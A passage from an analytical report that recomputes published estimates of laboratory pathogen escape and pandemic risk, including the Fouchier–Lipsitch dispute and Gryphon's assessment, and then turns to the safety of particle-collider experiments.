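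The second fault makes the rate too high. An endnote in Klotz's later manuscript, *The Potential Pandemic Influenza Research Enterprise*, which did not go through peer review, explains that the register counts "entities", such as a university or a company, and that one entity may hold several high-containment laboratories. The 2,044 are therefore entity-years rather than laboratory-years. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler et al., 2013) puts the number of BSL-3 laboratories in the United States at 1,362 in 2008. If all of them had belonged to registered entities for the whole seven years, there would have been 9,534 laboratory-years, and the rate would be 0.04%. That assumption is extreme, but the second fault could still outweigh the first.

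### Counting by the worker

CDC officials preferred to measure infections per worker. About 10,000 people had permission to work with select agents in any one year, so 11 infections in seven years come to 1.6 per 10,000 workers a year. CIDRAP News compares this with 15.9 to 22.3 illnesses per 10,000 workers in other research and development facilities, and quotes a biosafety specialist at the University of Chicago who took the figures as good news. They are good news for the workers, but the same 11 infections also come to 0.54% per entity-year, which gives ten entities a 42% chance of at least one infection over ten years.

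A much higher rate comes from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), one of the NIH's research institutes, which is usually quoted as having had three infections in 634,500 hours of BSL-3 work. Assuming 2,000 hours per full-time year, that is 317 worker-years, or one infection per 106 worker-years. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, quotes figures by the risk researcher Daniel Rozell that are consistent with about one infection per 100 worker-years.

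The NIAID rate is about sixty times the CDC's rate per worker. Part of the gap must come from measuring NIAID's rate by hours worked and the CDC's by the number of people with clearance. Someone who enters the laboratory for an hour a month counts as much in the CDC's denominator as someone who works there every day. NIAID may also have been better at noticing infections, and with only three of them, luck could account for some of the difference.

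The total depends heavily on which rate is used. At NIAID's rate, a laboratory with ten full-time workers would expect 0.095 infections a year. That count includes infections that people noticed in time, which are not escapes. If 4 in 11 infections went undetected, as in the CDC's review, the laboratory's escape rate would be about 3.4% a year, 17 times the usual figure.

### The estimates since 2012

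Klotz and Sylvester published the first of the compounding estimates in 2012, after virologists had made a bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. According to Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk*, Klotz searched the scientific literature for laboratories that worked with SARS or especially risky strains of influenza, and found 42. Klotz then used a government risk assessment and past incidents to estimate the chance of an escape at 0.3% a year.

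HuffPost's *Managing Risks That Endanger Health*, a post by the two authors, gives the result as an 80% chance of at least one escape in 12.8 years. The arithmetic is right:

42 × 12.8 = 538 laboratory-years, and 1 − 0.997^538 = 80%

Undark reports the same estimate as an even chance within five and a half years, and that arithmetic is also correct. It adds that Klotz now calls these results out of date. The 12.8-year period ended in 2025, but no one can check the forecast because an unnoticed infection leaves no record.

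Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, used the lower rate of two per 1,000 laboratory-years. They found a risk of nearly 20% for ten laboratories working for a decade, and the formula gives 18.1%. They describe the event as a laboratory-acquired infection, but the rate they used counts only infections that went undetected or unreported. If all infections count, the risk is the 42% calculated above from the CDC's 11 cases.

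Klotz and Sylvester published the same calculation a few months later, with the same 18% result, and called the event an escape. They added a worst case from the plans for a federal animal-disease laboratory in Kansas. Its first risk assessment implied a chance of about 70% that foot-and-mouth virus would get out and cause an infection within 50 years, or 2.4% a year. Ten laboratories with that rate would have a 91% chance of at least one escape in ten years.

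The Department of Homeland Security later cut its estimate for the building from 70% to 0.11%, which lowers the yearly rate about a thousandfold. A National Research Council committee rejected the new figure, partly because it relied on "overly optimistic and unsupported estimates of human error rates". Klotz and Sylvester side with the committee because it had nothing to gain. Still, two official estimates for the same building that differ this much are a poor basis for either a worst-case or a best-case estimate.

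The 2019 estimate has better data behind it. Klotz searched for papers published from 2012 to 2018 on flu viruses that spread between mammals or that had caused past pandemics, and found 14 entities doing such work. This is a minimum, because the search would miss unpublished research and some papers in languages other than English. The select-agent reports now covered 2003 to 2017, with 4,067 entity-years and ten infections that had clearly gone undetected or unreported. Four more were doubtful. The two rates are

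10 / 4,067 = 0.246% and 14 / 4,067 = 0.344%

Over five years, 14 entities make 70 entity-years, and the chance of at least one escape in that time is 15.8% or 21.4%, which matches Klotz's figures.

| Estimate | Yearly rate | Laboratories × years | Published total | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klotz and Sylvester, 2012 | 0.3% | 42 × 12.8 | 80% | 80.1% |
| Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014 | 0.2% | 10 × 10 | nearly 20% | 18.1% |
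| Klotz and Sylvester, 2014 | 0.2% | 10 × 10 | 18% | 18.1% |
| Klotz, 2015 | 0.2% | 30 × 10 | 45% | 45.2% |
| Klotz, 2019, clear cases | 0.246% | 14 × 5 | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Klotz, 2019, with doubtful cases | 0.344% | 14 × 5 | 21.4% | 21.4% |

The multiplication is correct in every row of the table. The totals range from 16% to 80% mostly because they cover between 70 and 538 laboratory-years. The rates are all between 0.2% and 0.35%, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the estimates are not independent. One person contributed to five of the six rows, Lipsitch and Galvani cite the 2012 article for their rate, and the infections behind the 2014 figure are also in the 2019 data.

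The 2019 numerator needs a correction too. It counts people, and the ten people fell ill in only seven incidents, since one entry covers three workers with tularaemia and another covers two with Q fever. Several infections from one accident have a common cause, and for the chance of at least one escape they count once. With seven incidents, the five-year total falls from 15.8% to 11%. Adding the four doubtful cases brings it to 17% instead of 21%. (The 2014 numerator already counted incidents. Klotz's later table lists six people for those four.)

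A second set of records gives far higher figures. Through a freedom-of-information request, Klotz obtained 187 reports made to the NIH of accidents with genetically modified pathogens. They include 13 undetected or unreported infections across 58 entities between 2004 and 2017. If each entity is counted only from the year of its first report, the rate is 2.8% per entity per year, based on 458 entity-years. If all 58 are counted for the whole period, it is 1.6%, based on 812. At these rates, the chance of at least one escape from 14 entities in five years would be 68% to 87%.

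This estimate may be too high. Entities that never had an accident never filed a report, so their safe years are missing from both denominators. Four of the 13 infections were also latent tuberculosis, which a person can't pass on unless it later becomes active. Excluding those four and using the larger denominator lowers the five-year chance to 54%, which is still several times the select-agent figure. Klotz, who relies on the lower numbers, calls the gap a mystery.

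In a study completed for the US government in 2016, the research firm Gryphon Scientific instead modelled how particular mishaps could combine. According to Undark, Gryphon estimated that American influenza and coronavirus laboratories would cause one accidental infection every 3 to 8.5 years. That implies a 69% to 96% chance of at least one in a decade. The range would match the CDC's rate for infections of all kinds, 0.54% per entity per year, if 22 to 62 entities did such work. However, Gryphon doubted in its report that anyone could estimate the absolute risk accurately, because data on human error in laboratories are sparse.

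### Where 0.003 came from

The 2019 estimate has since picked up an error. Cohen and colleagues cite Klotz for a yearly release probability of 0.003 per laboratory and a five-year total of 15.8% for 14 laboratories. The two numbers don't belong together, since

1 − 0.997^70 = 19.0%

The 15.8% goes with a rate of 0.00246, which rounds to 0.002, so rounding alone doesn't explain the mismatch. Cohen and colleagues may instead have paired the lower total with Klotz's higher rate, 0.00344, which does round to 0.003. Or they may have taken the rate from the 2012 article, which used 0.3% and is the one in their reference list.

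The rest can't come from the 2012 article, because the data run to 2017. The 15.8% comes from the later manuscript, and the pandemic risk of about 2.5% that Cohen and colleagues quote beside it almost certainly does too. The manuscript gives 2.5% as the product of 15% and 15.8%, but that product is 2.4%. Multiplying the manuscript's one-year risk by five does give 2.5%.

The slip changes little, because ten infections are compatible with any rate from about 0.12% to 0.45%, and so with a five-year total from 8% to 27%. Both 15.8% and 19% are well inside that range. But a reader checking the figure will look in an article that doesn't contain it.

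### What the accident record can test

Lists of known accidents offer a limited independent check. Cohen and colleagues cite a catalogue of more than 50 accidental exposures to high-consequence pathogens between 1975 and 2016. Many of its entries are exposures that caused no infection, and some concern cattle. Most come from the United States, where journalists and campaigners can demand official records. The catalogue has 71 events in total, including deliberate attacks, and an earlier search of the medical literature had found only three of them. Such lists can prove that escapes happen, but they can't give a rate because they don't count the laboratory-years over which the accidents occurred.

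SARS comes closer to a real test because few laboratories held the virus. After the natural outbreak ended in 2003, a student in Singapore and a researcher in Taiwan caught the virus in laboratories that year. Two researchers in Beijing were infected in 2004 after handling samples in which some virus had survived an attempt to inactivate it. They infected several people outside the laboratory, one of whom died.

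Klotz and Sylvester say their estimate of a 0.2% chance of escape per laboratory per year is consistent with these three escapes. That seems unlikely unless a great many laboratories were working with SARS, because at that rate three escapes take an average of 1,500 laboratory-years. HuffPost refers to "dozens" of laboratories with the virus in 2012. If there were already 50 in 2003 and 2004, that would be 100 laboratory-years, with 0.2 escapes expected and about a 0.1% chance of three or more.

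That comparison is a little unfair because it uses only the two worst years. Undark counts at least five escapes of SARS viruses in 20 years, which would be 0.5% a year for each of the same 50 laboratories. This crude figure still suggests that the usual rate is too low for SARS. The cluster of escapes at the start is also consistent with a risk that was high while the work was new and fell afterwards.

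The most consequential and least certain case is the H1N1 influenza strain that appeared in 1977 and caused illness and death around the world until 2009. Lipsitch and Galvani write that it is thought to have come from a laboratory accident, and Klotz and Sylvester list it among laboratory escapes. Human action almost certainly brought the virus back, but it may have come through a trial of a live vaccine, and some have suggested a deliberate release. If a vaccine trial was responsible, the episode shows that research can start a pandemic, but it does not belong in a count of infected laboratory workers. The origin of COVID-19 is unresolved.

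### How many laboratories there are

Merler and colleagues counted 38 BSL-4 laboratories worldwide, using data from 2010 and 2011. Cohen and colleagues report that 51 were operating by 2023, with three more under construction and 15 planned. The total number of BSL-3 laboratories is unknown, but Cohen and colleagues say it is at least in the thousands and probably rising.

None of the infections behind the 0.2% rate happened at BSL-4, and the NIH reports contain no BSL-4 incidents at all, so the rate may not apply to BSL-4 laboratories. If it did, 51 of them would have one escape a decade on average, and a 64% chance of at least one in ten years. The BSL-4 count is also the wrong one to use for much of the flu research that causes the most concern, because that work goes on at BSL-3 or in enhanced versions of it.

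If we take "thousands" of BSL-3 laboratories to mean 3,000, the same rate gives six escapes a year. Nearly all would have little effect on the wider world, because many of these laboratories belong to hospitals or handle pathogens that don't spread easily between people.

The relevant count is the number of laboratories working with potential pandemic pathogens, but none of these estimates cites an official register of them. TheCounts used are 10, 14, 30 and 42. In the 2015 letter, Klotz took the number of laboratories then under a US funding pause, 15, and doubled it to allow for work elsewhere. If each laboratory has a 0.2% chance of an escape per year, ten laboratories reach an even chance of at least one escape in about 35 years, and 42 laboratories in about eight.

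### What goes unreported

If laboratories report only a fraction of their escapes, the true rate is the reported rate divided by that fraction. The effect for ten laboratories over ten years, starting from a reported rate of 0.2%, is as follows.

| Share of escapes reported | True yearly rate | Chance of at least one escape |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.2% | 18% |
| Half | 0.4% | 33% |
| One in five | 1% | 63% |
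| One in ten | 2% | 87% |

Nobody knows which row is right. Reports to the CDC rose from 16 in the first year of its review to 269 in 2010, and CDC officials attributed the increase mainly to better guidance about the rules. Accidents themselves are unlikely to have increased seventeenfold, so the early counts must have missed many incidents.

Laboratories and their workers have little incentive to report accidents, since the worker may be blamed and the laboratory may lose funding. HHS OIG's *Entities' Experiences and Perceptions of Reporting the Theft, Loss, or Release* (2018), a review by the US health department's inspector general, raises the possibility that institutions with no reports for years are under-reporting, and that they may pose more of a risk than those that report regularly. A laboratory with no reported accidents could therefore be very safe, or it could be keeping its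 accidents secret.

Data from outside the United States are even sparser. Lipsitch and Galvani consider American rules and enforcement relatively strict, so a rate based on American laboratories may underestimate the worldwide rate even if every American report is complete.

Missing reports can make a calculated rate too high or too low. In Klotz's NIH data, entities that have never reported anything are missing from both the numerator and the denominator, so the rate is too high if most of them had no infections to report. The select-agent figures take their denominator from a register, so missing reports can only make that rate too low.

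Blood tests could settle part of the question, because an infection usually leaves antibodies behind even when the worker never felt ill. Cohen and colleagues suggest testing laboratory staff anonymously for signs of past infections that nobody detected. Anonymity would remove much of the reason to keep quiet, and the tests would provide a numerator for the infection rate that doesn't depend on anyone having noticed the accident.

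## How likely is an escape to start a pandemic, and why do estimates differ so widely?

Most escapes don't start a pandemic. After the student in Singapore fell ill with SARS in 2003, investigators traced 84 contacts, quarantined 25 of them at home and found no further infections. So the yearly risk of a pandemic is the risk of an escape multiplied by the chance that the escape spreads worldwide. Estimates differ far more on the chance of worldwide spread than on the risk of an escape. In the dispute over flu research described below, estimates of the chance of worldwide spread range from 1 in 400,000 to 60%.

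### How an outbreak dies out by chance

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. If R0 is below one, each generation of cases is smaller on average than the last, and the outbreak always ends. If R0 is above one, the outbreak can grow, but it may still end by chance while only a few people are infected, for example because the first patient happens to stay at home that week.

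Simple branching models calculate the chance of this. Let q be the probability that the chain of infections from one case eventually dies out. If the first person infects nobody, the chain has already ended. If that person infects two others, both of their chains have to die out, which has probability q². Adding up the possibilities gives

q = P(0) + P(1)q + P(2)q² + P(3)q³ + …

where P(k) is the chance that one case infects exactly k people. The chance that the outbreak takes off is 1 − q, using the smallest q that solves the equation.

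The answer depends on both R0 and how evenly the infections are shared out. The table gives the equation's solutions for three standard distributions.

| How cases differ | Cases that infect nobody, at R0 = 1.5 | Chance of taking off, at R0 = 1.5 | Chance of taking off, at R0 = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance differences only (Poisson) | 22% | 58% | 80% |
| Moderate differences (geometric) | 40% | 33% | 50% |
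| A few people cause most infections (negative binomial, dispersion 0.1) | 76% | 7% | 11% |

*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) gives a range of about 5% to 60% for estimates from simple models. The table covers almost all of that range at a single value of R0, so even someone who knew exactly how many people the average case infects could be wrong about the probability of a pandemic by a factor of eight. An accident that infects several workers at once is more dangerous, because the chain of infections from every worker has to die out to avoid a pandemic. With three infected workers, the 33% in the middle row becomes 70%.

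### A simulated escape in Rotterdam

In *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, Merler and colleagues modeled individual people instead of averages. They used census data to simulate a Dutch population with realistic households, schools and workplaces, then infected one worker at a Rotterdam laboratory with a new strain of flu. They counted the escape as contained if the disease disappeared within five months and caused fewer than 1,000 cases.

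In the simulation, if nobody intervened, the chance of an uncontained outbreak rose from about 25% at an R0 of 1.1 to more than 80% at an R0 above 2. Authorities could close the laboratory, quarantine its workers' households, trace contacts and shut most schools within 30 kilometres for three weeks. With these measures, the chance fell below 10% for any R0 under 1.5, and most of the contained outbreaks ended after about three infections. Containment was much less reliable for a virus that spreads as well as the 1918 flu, with an R0 of 1.8 or more.

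These results assume that the authorities act three days after the first warning and find 60% of the infected close contacts. For R0 below 1.5, an escape in rural Wales was three to five times less likely to lead to an outbreak than an escape in London.

In 5% to 15% of the simulated escapes of the more transmissible strains, nobody noticed until it was too late to respond. Klotz cites this range as the chance that an escape leads to a pandemic, but it leaves out escapes that the authorities detect and still fail to contain. Lipsitch and Inglesby take a figure of 10% to 20% from the same simulation for the chance that an escape spreads widely.

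The two factors also have to describe the same kind of escape. The usual escape rate of 0.2% counts only infections that went undetected or unreported, so the best chance to stop them has already passed. Multiplying it by a chance of spread that assumes a quick response counts the benefit of detection twice. Sick relatives or colleagues might still raise the alarm, so the right chance of spread for these escapes is probably between the simulation's results with and without containment. That would put it above the 10% that Klotz uses for illustration, at least for a virus that spreads well.

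### From a laboratory-year to a death toll

Lipsitch and Inglesby made their estimate in support of a US pause in funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more virulent or transmissible. They multiplied the 0.2% by their range for the chance of spread:

0.2% × 5% = 0.01%, and 0.2% × 60% = 0.12%

They round the second result and put the risk of a pandemic at 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year. At that risk, ten laboratories working for ten years would have a 1% to 10% chance of causing at least one pandemic. When they instead use the NIAID record of about one infection per 100 full-time worker-years, they get a pandemic risk of 0.05% to 0.6% per full-time worker-year.

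To estimate the death toll, they assume that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's 7 billion people, the same share as in past flu pandemics, and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. The 60% figure is close to the death rate among known human cases of H5N1 bird flu. The corrected version in *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (2015) gives a toll of 20 million to 1.6 billion deaths. Multiplying that toll by the probability of a pandemic gives an expected 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year.

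The top of that range is 800 times the bottom. Uncertainty about spread accounts for a factor of ten, and most of the rest comes from uncertainty about how deadly the virus would be. Lipsitch and Inglesby call the calculation illustrative. They say it might be too high because, among other reasons, most of this work takes place in enhanced BSL-3 laboratories and a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people. They also give reasons it might be too low, such as the chance that the work will move to countries with weaker standards.

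### Fouchier's precautions

Fouchier objected that a general rate for American laboratories is a poor guide to the rate at his own in Rotterdam. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, he describes airtight cabinets under negative pressure, which staff reach into through fitted gloves. Filters clean the air twice before it leaves the building. Only experienced staff may enter, and they work in pairs when handling animals. They are vaccinated against H5N1, take antiviral drugs after any possible exposure and then go into quarantine.

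He expressed these precautions and other differences as a series of reductions, which the table lists as factors relative to Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure per laboratory-year.

| Step | Cuts the risk by a factor of | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Count only viral infections, and treat zero as "fewer than one" | 4 | CDC reports |
| Count ten workers, where the average registered laboratory had 34 | 3.4 | CDC reports |
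| Cabinets, protective clothing, training, working in pairs | 10 | assumption |
| Vaccination prevents infection | 2.9 | 65% efficacy in healthy adults |
| Antiviral drugs prevent infection | 5 | 80% efficacy |
| Vaccinated and treated people give off less virus | 100 | assumption, citing studies |
| Quarantine cuts contacts from about 100 to one or none | 100 | laboratory policy |
| The virus is adapted to ferrets | 2 | assumption |

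The first five steps lead to the infection risk quoted earlier, 1 in 10 million per worker-year or 1 in a million per year for the whole laboratory. The last three reduce the chance of onward spread from between 5% and 60% to between 2.5 and 30 in a million. Multiplying the laboratory's infection risk by the higher figure gives 3 in 100 billion per year, or one event in 33 billion years. This is effectively Fouchier's estimate for a pandemic, because he started from the chance of worldwide spread, although he calls the event an infection "with onward transmission".

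Together the steps reduce the risk by a factor of about 40 million. The infection rate accounts for a factor of 2,000 and the chance of spread for a factor of 20,000, so the larger disagreement is about what happens after someone is infected.

Fouchier is surely right that sealed cabinets and vaccines make a difference, and a general rate leaves out much of that difference. His argument that a decade of flu transmission studies had produced no recorded infections is weaker. Even if six laboratories had done this work throughout the decade, we could use the rule of three to exclude only infection rates above 5% per laboratory per year.

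### The answer from Lipsitch and Inglesby

Lipsitch and Inglesby dispute almost every row of the table in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*. They call both the factor of ten for cabinets and training and the factor of 100 for quarantine arbitrary. By the rule of three, 2,044 laboratory-years without a viral infection only put the rate below 0.15%, hardly lower than the 0.2% they started from. Even that limit is too low, since many of those laboratory-years come from laboratories that work on bacteria.

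They also argue that Fouchier counts vaccines and drugs twice. Many of the workers in the CDC's figures already had both, so the 0.2% is largely a rate of infections that occurred despite them. They find evidence that vaccination and treatment reduce the amount of virus a patient passes on five- to eightfold, not 100-fold.

Other objections concern accidents outside Fouchier's calculation. In three incidents at CDC laboratories that had recently come to light, staff sent out material they wrongly believed to be harmless, or free of a dangerous flu virus. Airtight cabinets can't protect people in another building who don't know what they have received. Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*, answers that none of these incidents infected anyone. It is fair not to count them as infections, but they still show how a pathogen can get around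 the precautions he lists.

Multiplying the factors also ignores the possibility that several safeguards fail for the same reason. Antiviral treatment and quarantine work only if somebody notices the exposure. Suppose that 5% of infections go unnoticed and that the response to the other 95% is perfect. The drugs, the quarantine and the reduced shedding together then cut the risk by a factor of at most 20, not counting the vaccine's own effect. Fouchier's figures for the three multiply to 50,000. Allowing for this one common cause shortens his estimate of 33 billion years by a factor of 2,500, to about 13 million years, which would still make the laboratory very safe.

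The two sides also disagree about how dangerous the virus would be to people. Fouchier argues that adapting a virus to ferrets tends to weaken it in people, just as passing viruses through animals or cells weakened them for use in several vaccines. He adds that no ferret infected through the air died. Lipsitch and Inglesby reply that there were only six such ferrets, so the true death rate could be as high as 46%, and that all six ferrets given the virus directly into the windpipe died. They also note that Fouchier had earlier called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". They accept that it might not spread well in people, but think this lowers the risk only modestly.

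### Thirty laboratories for ten years

Klotz moved the argument from one laboratory to the whole field, with three possible escape rates.

| Yearly escape rate | Where it comes from | One laboratory, ten years | Thirty laboratories, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | CDC reports | 2% | 45% |
| 0.02% | Klotz's guess for a laboratory with rigorous safety practices | 0.2% | 5.8% |
| 0.0001% | Fouchier's calculation | 0.001% | 0.03% |

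These are the chances of at least one escape. If each escape has a 10% chance of spreading worldwide, the chance of at least one pandemic from the thirty laboratories is 5.8%, 0.6% or 0.003%.

Klotz considers even the bottom row unacceptable. The 4,200 expected deaths calculated earlier come to 14 per laboratory per year, and Klotz says that no board reviewing research on human subjects would approve a project with 14 potential deaths a year. But this argument uses Fouchier's infection rate and ignores his estimate of spread. If both figures are right, the expected toll for all thirty laboratories over ten years is about one death, even if a pandemic would kill 140 million people.

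In his reply to Klotz, Fouchier says that "just over a handful" of laboratories had worked on airborne transmission of bird flu, all with rigorous precautions. If there were six, the 45% in the top row would become 11%. That lowers the expected number of escapes by a factor of five, much less than the factor of 2,000 by which the choice of escape rate changes it.

Fouchier also concedes that his factor of ten is an assumption that needs further analysis, that vaccines aren't readily available for some of the strains, and that biosafety measures can't stop someone from deliberately taking a virus out of the laboratory. He thinks the lack of vaccines increases the risk modestly and that other security measures guard against deliberate removal. The figure of "once in 33 billion years" for his laboratory is therefore an estimate based partly on assumption, not a measured rate, though these points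 don't establish what the right rate is.

### What such numbers are worth

*Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research* (Rozell, 2015) reviewed the competing assessments while the US government was waiting for an independent one. Rozell reports that critics saw the mistakes at government laboratories as a general failure of the kind of safety procedures that Fouchier's result depends on.

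Neither estimate is well supported. Lipsitch and Inglesby rely on accident records that are probably incomplete, as Rozell also notes. Fouchier assumes that procedures work as intended, but the evidence for this comes partly from the same records. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* adds that past rates may not apply to the future, because safety equipment has improved and new laboratories have opened under different regulators.

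An estimate as low as Fouchier's needs especially strong support. If there were even a 1 in 1,000 chance that his reasoning was wrong and the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range was right, the yearly risk would be 1 in 10 million, more than 3,000 times his figure. Almost all of that risk would come from the chance that he was wrong. The higher estimates don't have this problem, though they could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. They are more useful for finding which inputs matter most than for deciding whether a particular laboratory is safe enough.

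The independent assessment, by Gryphon Scientific, put the risk of a pandemic caused by an accident in US research of this kind at 0.002% to 0.1% a year, as reported in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017). That is below the critics' estimates but far closer to them than to Fouchier's. For the 15 laboratories that Klotz counted under the US funding pause, Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates would give a combined risk of 0.15% to 1.5% a year, which is 15 to 75 times Gryphon's. Fouchier's rate would give less than 1 in 2 billion a year, and even the bottom of Gryphon's range is more than 40,000 times higher than that.

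Gryphon and the critics seem to disagree mostly about how likely an infection is to spread. Gryphon expected an infection every 3 to 8.5 years. If its two estimates cover the same laboratories, fewer than 1 in 100 of those infections would lead to a pandemic, whereas Lipsitch and Inglesby assume at least 1 in 20. This may be partly because Gryphon includes infections that staff notice in time and infections with strains to which many people are already immune.

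### A century of research worldwide

Millett and Snyder-Beattie extended Gryphon's range to the whole world. They doubled it to include deliberate misuse, which Gryphon judged to be about as serious a risk as accidents, then multiplied it by four on the assumption that a quarter of the relevant research takes place in the United States. This gave a 0.016% to 0.8% chance each year of a pandemic caused by research. By Fouchier's count, natural flu pandemics have occurred about once every 30 years, or 3.3% a year, which would make them roughly 4 to 200 times as likely.

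Over a century, the formula for E gives

1 − 0.99984^100 = 1.6%, and 1 − 0.992^100 = 55%

A 1.6% risk would add modestly to the natural danger, while a 55% risk would make a pandemic caused by research more likely than not. Both figures hold only if the yearly risk stays the same for a hundred years. If the yearly risk halved every twenty years, the 55% would fall to about 20%. If it grew by 2% a year because more laboratories took up the research, the 1.6% would rise to about 5%.

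The scaling also assumes that laboratories elsewhere are as safe as American ones and that misuse is as likely in every country as in the United States, but nobody has measured either. The American share of a quarter is an assumption too. If the true share were a half, every yearly risk in the range would be half as large.

A less obvious assumption is that no single unknown affects the risk of all the experiments. Suppose the 0.8% is an average of two equally likely cases. In one, laboratory-made flu strains can't spread among people, as Fouchier suspects, and in the other, the yearly risk is 1.6%. The chance of a pandemic within a century is then 40% instead of 55%. Strains differ, so the real reduction is probably smaller, and it wouldn't apply to natural viruses that already spread among people.

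Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe their estimates as rough first guesses that could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. They also suppose that 1 in 10,000 of these pandemics would cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilization, a number they call "somewhat arbitrary". On that assumption, the risk of such an outcome is at most 8 in 10 million per year, or about 1 in 12,500 over a century.

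### Testing the workers

Lowering the chance that an escape spreads reduces the risk of a pandemic as much as lowering the escape rate by the same proportion. Cohen and colleagues simulated one way to do this, by routinely testing laboratory staff and isolating anyone who tests positive. Their model has 20 laboratory workers and 980 people in the surrounding community, with an average of eight close contacts each. One worker catches a virus resembling the original strain of SARS-CoV-2, with an R0 of about 2, and the simulation follows the next 100 days.

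Without routine testing, the infection led to an outbreak of 50 or more people in 42% of runs. The table shows how much testing reduced that share. The pessimistic column assumes a test that catches at most 50% of infections and a two-day delay before isolation, and the optimistic one assumes 80% and one day.

| Tests per worker per week | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 20% |
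| 2 | 24% | 16% |
| 5 | 19% | 12% |

Even a mediocre weekly test cuts the risk by more than a quarter, because many infected people pass on the virus before they feel ill or without ever feeling ill. At the CDC's rate of 0.54% for infections of all kinds, ten laboratories working with such a virus for ten years would have a 20% chance of at least one outbreak of this size. Testing would lower that to between 6% and 15%.

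The simulated community is too small to show whether an outbreak of 50 people would grow into a pandemic. The model also leaves out false positives, which Cohen and colleagues name as a question for further research and which could be the main practical obstacle to frequent testing. Twenty workers tested five times a week take 5,200 tests a year, so a test that wrongly flags 1 healthy person in 200 would raise 26 false alarms a year. At the CDC's infection rate, a laboratory of this size would have one real infection in almost two centuries, and even at NIAID's much higher rate per worker it would have one about every five years. Staff would soon expect positive results to be wrong. A second test before any long isolation would remove many of the false alarms but add some delay. Routine screening is feasible, since Boston University's high-containment centre used it to look for COVID-19 caught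 in the community while running experiments on the virus.

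## Does running more particle-collider experiments raise the risk?

Repeating a particle-collider experiment adds far less risk than it would if each run carried an independent risk. Whether a collision can destroy the Earth depends on the laws of physics, which are the same at every collider in every year, so the uncertainty about any danger is mostly shared between runs. In a pathogen laboratory, by contrast, each year of work brings new chances of an accident, such as a torn glove or a needle slip. A new kind of collision can still introduce a new uncertainty.

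The dispute over collider safety began in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together at record energies. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek set off the dispute while trying to calm a worry about black holes, when he mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that RHIC might make strangelets, a new form of matter. Wilczek thought a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but the press took up the story and Brookhaven commissioned a safety review. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza, Wilczek and a fourth author, examined three ways in which a collision might end the world and rejected all of them.

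### Strangelets, vacuum decay and black holes

A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, describe how one might consume the Earth. A negatively charged strangelet would attract a positively charged nucleus and absorb it. If it then captured electrons and became negative again, it would attract another nucleus, and so on. Once it reached about a third of a billionth of a gram, it would be heavy enough to sink to the Earth's centre, where it could grow until it had turned the whole planet into a ball about 100 metres in radius. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless on Earth, because it would gather electrons and sit in the surrounding material like any other nucleus.

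Jaffe and colleagues argue that a catastrophe needs four unlikely things to be true together:

- Strange matter has to be stable in large amounts. Physicists have searched for it and found none.
- Very small strangelets have to last about a ten-millionth of a second, long enough to come to rest. Theory suggests that surface effects make small lumps unstable.
- The stable form has to be negatively charged. Strange quarks are heavier than the other two kinds, so strange matter should contain fewer of them, which would leave it positive.
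- A collision has to be able to make a strangelet. Strangelets are cold and dense, while colliding gold nuclei are extremely hot, and the review repeats a comparison with making an ice cube in a furnace.

The review also estimates how rarely a collision would produce a strangelet. In data from an older accelerator, each extra proton or neutron in a clump made it about fifty times rarer, and the reviewers assumed that each strange quark made it another five times rarer. A strangelet as heavy as 20 protons, with one unit of negative charge, needs 22 strange quarks and would appear about once in 10^46 collisions. RHIC was planned to run 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years, so its chance of making one would be 2 in 10^35.

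Vacuum decay would be worse, since it would not stop at the Earth. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and if it isn't, a violent enough disturbance could start a bubble of lower-energy vacuum. The bubble would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The risk depends on how tightly a collision concentrates its energy rather than on the total energy, which the reviewers note is far lower than when a batter hits a fastball. Theory suggests that RHIC falls well short of the necessary concentration, but Jaffe and colleagues concede that theory alone can't give a definite answer.

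A black hole forms when a mass M fits inside a radius R so small that

2GM / (Rc²) = 1

where G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. For RHIC, Jaffe and colleagues put all the energy of a gold collision into the smallest region that the collision defines, and the left-hand side still came to only 10^-22.

### Compounding in reverse

Cosmic rays are nuclei and other particles that fly through space, some with far more energy than any collider can supply. They have been hitting one another, the Moon and the stars for billions of years without causing any known catastrophe. Physicists can therefore reverse the compounding argument, as the rule of three does, and use this long record to set an upper limit on the risk from a single collision.

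Let r be the chance that one collision causes the disaster. The chance that N natural collisions all pass safely is about exp(−Nr), so if none has caused the disaster, r is unlikely to be much more than 1/N. The risk from a collider that makes n collisions is then at most about n/N.

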